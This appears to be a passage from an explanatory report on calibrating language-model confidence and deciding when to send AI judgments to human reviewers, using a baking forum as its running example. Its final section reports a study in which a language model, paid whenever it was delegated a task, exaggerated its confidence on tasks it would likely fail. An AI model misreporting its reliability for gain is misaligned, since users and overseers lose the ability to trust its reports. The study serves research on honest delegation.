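where *w*_*q* is the task's importance, *n*_*q* the number of human labels it gets, and *A*_*q* the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If each label costs *c*_*q*, the best allocation makes *n*_*q* proportional to √(*w*_*q* *A*_*q* / *c*_*q*).

The forum could use the same square-root rule to measure the classifier's error rate in each region. If it records a check as 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which is 0.0196 for the recipe threads and 0.1476 for the diet threads. With equal importance and cost, the rule assigns 107 of 400 checks to recipes and 293 to diets. The total expected squared error is then 18% lower than with an even split.

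This calculation needs the error rates that the checks are supposed to measure. Ye and colleagues therefore start with a few labels for every task and update the allocation as they go. The next label goes to the task with the largest value of

*w*_*q*(estimated *A*_*q* + bonus) / (*c*_*q* *n*_*q*²).

The bonus is large when a task has few labels, so a task that seemed easy by chance is checked again. Dividing by *n*_*q*² reflects how quickly extra labels lose their value.

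In simulations with 100 tasks, this method matched the accuracy of an even split with 17.9% to 22.7% fewer human labels. On a real survey of 68 questions, where a language model predicted people's answers, the saving was at most 4.5%. With fewer than about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split was more accurate.

The trouble came mainly from yes-or-no questions. If the first few people happened to agree, the estimated variance dropped and the method stopped collecting answers too soon. An audit that records only right or wrong has the same problem. After 25 correct answers in a row, the estimated variance is zero, even though the true accuracy could be 87%. The forum should probably start by splitting its checks evenly across regions and adjust the split only after every region has a few dozen checks.

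Ye and colleagues used fixed pools of answers and did not test what happens when reliability changes during the process. That is a serious gap for an audit, because a region with a long record of 98% accuracy would get few new checks, and the old results would hide a recent decline. The forum could guard against this by setting a minimum number of monthly checks for every region and judging each month's checks separately. Fifty checks in each of 20 regions would come to 1,000 a month, which the forum counts as equivalent to 30 errors if one person does the reading. If the classifier were 98% accurate in every region, the five-error limit would cause a false alarm about once every 16 months.

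The results can also justify giving the model more to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents use data on demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval requirements, instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance. To do this, the forum would also need to check the classifier's unused answers in regions that moderators still handle. Otherwise, it would have no data to justify returning a region to the classifier after moderators had taken it over.

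## Applying the two rules to language models

The baking forum's classifier chose between two labels and gave each a probability. Suppose the forum now uses a language model to judge comments and answer members' questions about baking. An output rule needs a number for each answer, but a written answer doesn't come with one.

### Why a written answer has no single probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording.

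As Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, this says little about the meaning. A model that knows the capital of France might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.20, the meaning "Paris" has a probability of at least 0.85, although no single wording exceeds 0.40. The forum would want the sum over every wording *z* that has the meaning *k*:

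P(*k* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*).

A longer answer has too many possible wordings to list. Summing the probabilities of all the wordings would give the chance that the model produces the answer, which equals the chance that the answer is right only if the model is calibrated.

### Four substitutes

Token probabilities still work when the question has a fixed set of answers. Suppose the forum asks whether a comment breaks its rules, and the model's first token is "Yes" with probability 0.54 and "No" with probability 0.06. The other 0.40 belongs to openings such as "This". Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, divide the probability of the chosen answer by the total for the permitted answers, which gives 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.90 for "Yes". For free text, they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and apply the same formula to "Yes" and "No".

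This self-check may favor the model's own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models trained to follow instructions are more confident in an answer they appear to have written than in the same answer from a user. The self-check also needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't reveal.

The second substitute is to ask the model how confident it is, which anyone can do. The reply is more generated text, so it need not match the token probabilities. Access to those probabilities allows a finer score from the same question. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) averages over the ten possible digit answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the probability is split evenly between "7" (meaning 0.75) and "9" (meaning 0.95), the score is 0.85.

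The third substitute is agreement between repeated samples. The forum asks the model the same question 50 times, groups the answers by meaning, and uses the share in the largest group as the confidence. If 41 of the 50 answers agree, the confidence is 0.82. This estimates the sum over wordings directly, but it takes 50 times as much computation, and a mistake the model makes every time gets a confidence of 1.

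The last option is to train a separate predictor of correctness on past answers that someone has marked right or wrong. Gor and colleagues, who ran the trivia tournaments with AI teammates, tested predictors that each used one feature of the explanation that came with an AI's answer. The best feature was another model's rating of how well the explanation showed an understanding of the question. It predicted correctness 76% of the time, compared with about 59% for always predicting "right". The players' own choices followed other features, such as whether the explanation contained quotation marks. Like learning to defer, this approach needs labelled answers and can overfit.

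### How well calibrated they are

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a confidence with each answer. They scored the results with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875.

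Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. Nearly all of its stated confidences were close to 25% or above 80%, which would leave the forum with few thresholds to choose from. The companies have since released newer models, but scores varied so much within one generation that the forum would have to test whichever model it used.

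Such scores are hard to compare between models because they also depend on accuracy. Suppose two models state a confidence of 0.90 for every answer, and one is right 85% of the time and the other 60%. Their calibration errors are 0.05 and 0.30, and their Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.33. The first looks much better calibrated, but the forum can't use either model's confidence to decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of open models only on questions that both had answered correctly or both had got wrong. On those questions, the model with the better overall score was often the worse calibrated.

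No substitute is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three of them on 50 graduate-level science questions, using GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement between samples had the highest rank correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for a self-check). But stated confidence had a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve than agreement (0.30 against 0.44), and smaller is better. With only 50 questions, all these differences are within the margin of error. On competition mathematics, the model stated a usable confidence for only 3 of 50 problems.

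The confidence that small models state may vary too little to be useful. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

### What later training does to confidence

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, with a penalty of −log(probability) based on the probability it gave the token that comes next. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this should produce calibrated answers even though calibration isn't an explicit goal. Suppose that, for each question in a set, a model puts 70% of its probability on answers with one meaning, but that meaning is right for only 60% of the questions. Shifting some probability to other meanings would lower the penalty, so training should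 remove the error. This requires the model to be able to predict which answer it will give before it starts writing.

One study ran more than 650 experiments with models of up to 72 billion parameters, measuring confidence by agreement between 50 samples. Nearly all the models with only pretraining, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models with further training were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration on mathematics, where a model usually can't predict its answer before working it out. Pretrained models that reasoned this way were underconfident. On school mathematics, their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the samples.

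A language model's calibration depends on how it is trained after pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The pretrained version and a version trained to imitate example answers were better calibrated than a third, which had also trained on pairs of answers to favor the one marked as better. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objectives. Imitation keeps the penalty used in pretraining, while reinforcement learning shifts probability towards whatever earns more reward, and repeated updates can turn a slight advantage into near-certainty. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate but raised a measure of its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362.

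More training can fix some of this. Xie and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it to imitate correct answers. Its average calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Its AUROC, here the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, rose from 0.81 to 0.88. But the training covered the same seven tasks as the tests. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* tested another training method on both familiar and unfamiliar data. With stated confidence and agreement between samples combined, the calibration error fell from 18% to 10% on familiar data and from 31% to 18% on unfamiliar data, which is about the error on familiar data before the training.

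### Willingness to answer

A forum choosing a model might instead look at how often each model guesses. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. In late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort had the lowest rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, was third at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, at 79%, but wasn't among those three.

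The hallucination rate measures how often a model answers questions it would get wrong, not how well calibrated its confidence is. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers all 100, with a confidence of 0.99 when it is right and 0.01 when it is wrong. Its hallucination rate is 100%, but a confidence threshold would catch every mistake. The second declines 38 of the 40 questions it would get wrong and gives its 62 answers a confidence of 0.50. Its hallucination rate is 5%, but no threshold can separate its two wrong answers from the 60 right ones.

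Declining to answer is a deferral rule that the developer built into the model, with a threshold the forum didn't choose. Training may also have set that threshold too low. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model scores higher by guessing.

### Sending doubtful judgments to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested a confidence threshold on a real review task, in which a model and paid raters checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The model searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid judgments that agreed with the majority. If its confidence was 0.62 or lower, as it was for 280 sentences, the raters' majority vote decided instead.

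| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Raters alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Model, with raters deciding the doubtful ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with raters seeing the model's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The raters were less accurate than the model overall but more accurate on sentences where its confidence was low. Their accuracy also fell on those sentences, but much less than the model's, so a simple confidence threshold sent them roughly the right cases. The researchers chose 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain is slightly overstated. Other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the model alone.

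Each of the 280 sentences had about 5.5 ratings, so preventing 30 errors took roughly 1,540 ratings, or about 51 per error. The baking forum would accept at most 33 per error. With the model's evidence, the raters prevented about 67 errors at around 23 ratings each, which is within the forum's limit.

In a comparison of ten groups, showing raters search results with selected quotations raised their individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. No other display improved it significantly. Raters who saw the model's verdict together with its reasoning or confidence did worse than unaided raters on the sentences the model had misjudged. This is a particular danger after deferral, because the model misjudges two in five of the cases it passes on.

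In a later round, the evidence no longer helped the raters, and showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence, did harm. By then they had more practice, and their unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of the earlier gain from evidence may also have come from practice, since raters from previous rounds could take part again.

#### A threshold with a guarantee

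In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) choose the threshold more carefully for models that judge which of two texts people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases a model decides, and an acceptable chance of missing that target, such as 10%. The method starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step on a set of human-labelled comparisons. At each step it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement, and it stops before that limit passes 10%. With these settings, if 100 labelled comparisons are above the threshold, five disagreements are acceptable but six are too many.

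One test on summaries repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. Setting GPT-4 Turbo's threshold at 0.90, as if its confidence were calibrated, met the target in 42% of the splits. The paper's method met it in 91%, but its coverage was 56%, compared with 90% for the fixed threshold.

If a model's confidence in a comparison is too low, the method passes the comparison to a stronger model. Each model has its own threshold, so their scores don't need to be on the same scale. On a set of real chatbot conversations, the system judged 79% of the comparisons and agreed with people on more than 80% of those. Two cheap models made 88% of these decisions. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and a forum could send those cases to a person.

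The usual substitutes, token probabilities and stated confidence, ranked the cases poorly here, which limits coverage. For GPT-4 Turbo on one dataset, their AUROCs were 0.64 and 0.55. Jung and colleagues reached 0.72 by simulating annotators. They prompted the model five times, each time with five example judgments from a different real person, and averaged the probabilities, so disagreement between people lowers the score. These are old models, but the procedure works with any model and any score, as long as new cases resemble the labelled ones.

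### Routing by the kind of question

A region rule sends each question to the model or a person based on the question's type. Tests by Xie and colleagues suggest why the type matters. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model before its extra training, using a self-check to measure its confidence.

| Kind of question | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 92.5% | 0.07 |
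| Trivia, with a source text to read | 72.7% | 0.16 |
| Trivia, from memory | 54.2% | 0.26 |

A single threshold would treat a self-check of 0.90 as equally trustworthy in all three rows. The forum could instead let the model answer questions about scaling a recipe or about a recipe the member has pasted in, and leave questions that depend on the model's memory to experienced bakers. This wouldn't require a confidence score, but the forum would lose the model's good answers from memory, which are more than half of its answers to those questions. The self-check was also better at ranking those answers than at ranking the mathematics answers.

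The trivia tournaments give a rough idea of how much accuracy could improve if the better side answered each question. The AIs were more accurate than the people by over 20 percentage points on 45% of the bonus questions, and the people were more accurate by that margin on 11%. Both did badly on another 18%, so choosing between them would help little there. The organizers wrote the questions to expose each side's weaknesses, so the differences would probably be smaller on an ordinary forum.

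Besides the topic, players relied mainly on an AI's recent accuracy when deciding whether to let it answer alone. When choosing between answers already given, they cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35% and confidence scores in only 2%.

The players were probably wise to ignore the confidence scores. On one question about the periodic table, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, and another correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. Different people had built the two AIs, and their scores were not on a common scale. Gor and colleagues conclude that confidence works within one model but not for comparisons between models. They report no measurement for the first claim, and their evidence for the second is thin, since players relied on confidence in only about 11 of the decisions where the AIs disagreed. Jung and colleagues avoid the problem of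 mismatched scales by using separate thresholds. A forum with two models could also recalibrate both on the same labelled questions before comparing their scores.

For judgments of quality, the type of input to defer may be the subjective comparison. Jung and colleagues found that their system tended to withhold a verdict on comparisons that people also considered subjective, and that simple features such as length did not explain its choices. To turn this into a region rule, someone would still have to recognize subjective comparisons in advance, which is harder than looking for a keyword.

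### A permitted scope with a rising threshold

The proposal in *Toward a Science of Intent* to give AI agents written conditions for acting alone joins the two rules. The paper calls the permitted actions a delegation envelope. The conditions cover what the task is, which evidence counts, which methods the agent may use and whose authority it has. In the version with probabilities, an action *a* is inside the envelope if

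P(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(*R*(*a*)),

where *R*(*a*) is the seriousness of the action and α never falls as *R* rises.

The paper's example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone only on domestic trips, in the same cabin and below a set increase in fare. Within those limits, it may reserve a seat and draft a message to the traveller. It asks for approval if the fare increase is close to the limit, and it must always do so before changing an international trip.

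The threshold applies to all four conditions together, so each condition usually has to be more probable than the threshold itself. If each has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, the joint probability is only 0.81. That might be enough to reserve a seat, but if buying the ticket requires 0.95, each condition would need a probability of almost 0.99. The paper also points out that steps that are allowed separately may be forbidden together. For example, a company might let an employee draft payments and approve them, but not draft and approve the same payment.

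This probability is the chance that the agent has permission, which differs from the probabilities in Chow's rule. An agent can have permission to do something foolish. If a language model estimates this probability from the written conditions, the forum again relies on the four substitutes, with their errors. The paper reports no experiment, so we don't know how well such an estimate would work.

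### When the agent gains from a high score

So far, the score has depended only on the case and the model. Even if it was too high or ranked cases badly, the forum's use of it didn't affect it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a user can do a task herself or pay an agent a fee, smaller than her own cost of doing the task, to try it. The agent knows its true chance of success and reports "high" or "low". It earns the fee whenever she delegates, even if it fails, so only the risk of losing her trust discourages it from exaggerating.

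They prove that consistently honest reporting is not an equilibrium of the two-round game, because an agent can gain by departing from it. If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a "high" report to bad luck, so the agent could exaggerate without damaging its reputation. How much it exaggerates depends on how it values the present fee against later ones and on how much trust it has to lose.

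The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 98% of the tasks it was likely to complete and on 56% of those it was likely to fail. If there were 500 tasks of each kind, with success rates of 90% and 20%, an honest model would succeed on 90% of the tasks where it reported high confidence. This model would report high confidence on about 770 tasks and succeed on about 65% of them.

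In another test, the model estimated its chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence was 10 percentage points above its accuracy when the researchers simply asked for it, and 19 points above when it could gain a fee. With the fee, its confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well, as the gap in average confidence between them shrank from 0.29 to 0.14.

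A user who knew the agent's habits could recalibrate by reading "high" as 65%, but she still couldn't separate the exaggerated reports from the honest ones. Arghal and colleagues estimate that, because of the model's reporting, a trusting user would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent, and that 71% of this loss would remain even if she knew exactly how the agent reported. The main experiments used one language model and a simulated user, and the prompts made the reward explicit, so the figures may not apply to ordinary products. A comment classifier has no fee to gain, but the researchers note that training on people's approval can unintentionally produce similar incentives.

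A region rule based on audited results doesn't use the agent's own report, so the agent can't change who decides by exaggerating. But the user in this game sees results only for tasks she delegates, so to audit the agent she would have to delegate some tasks she expects it to fail.
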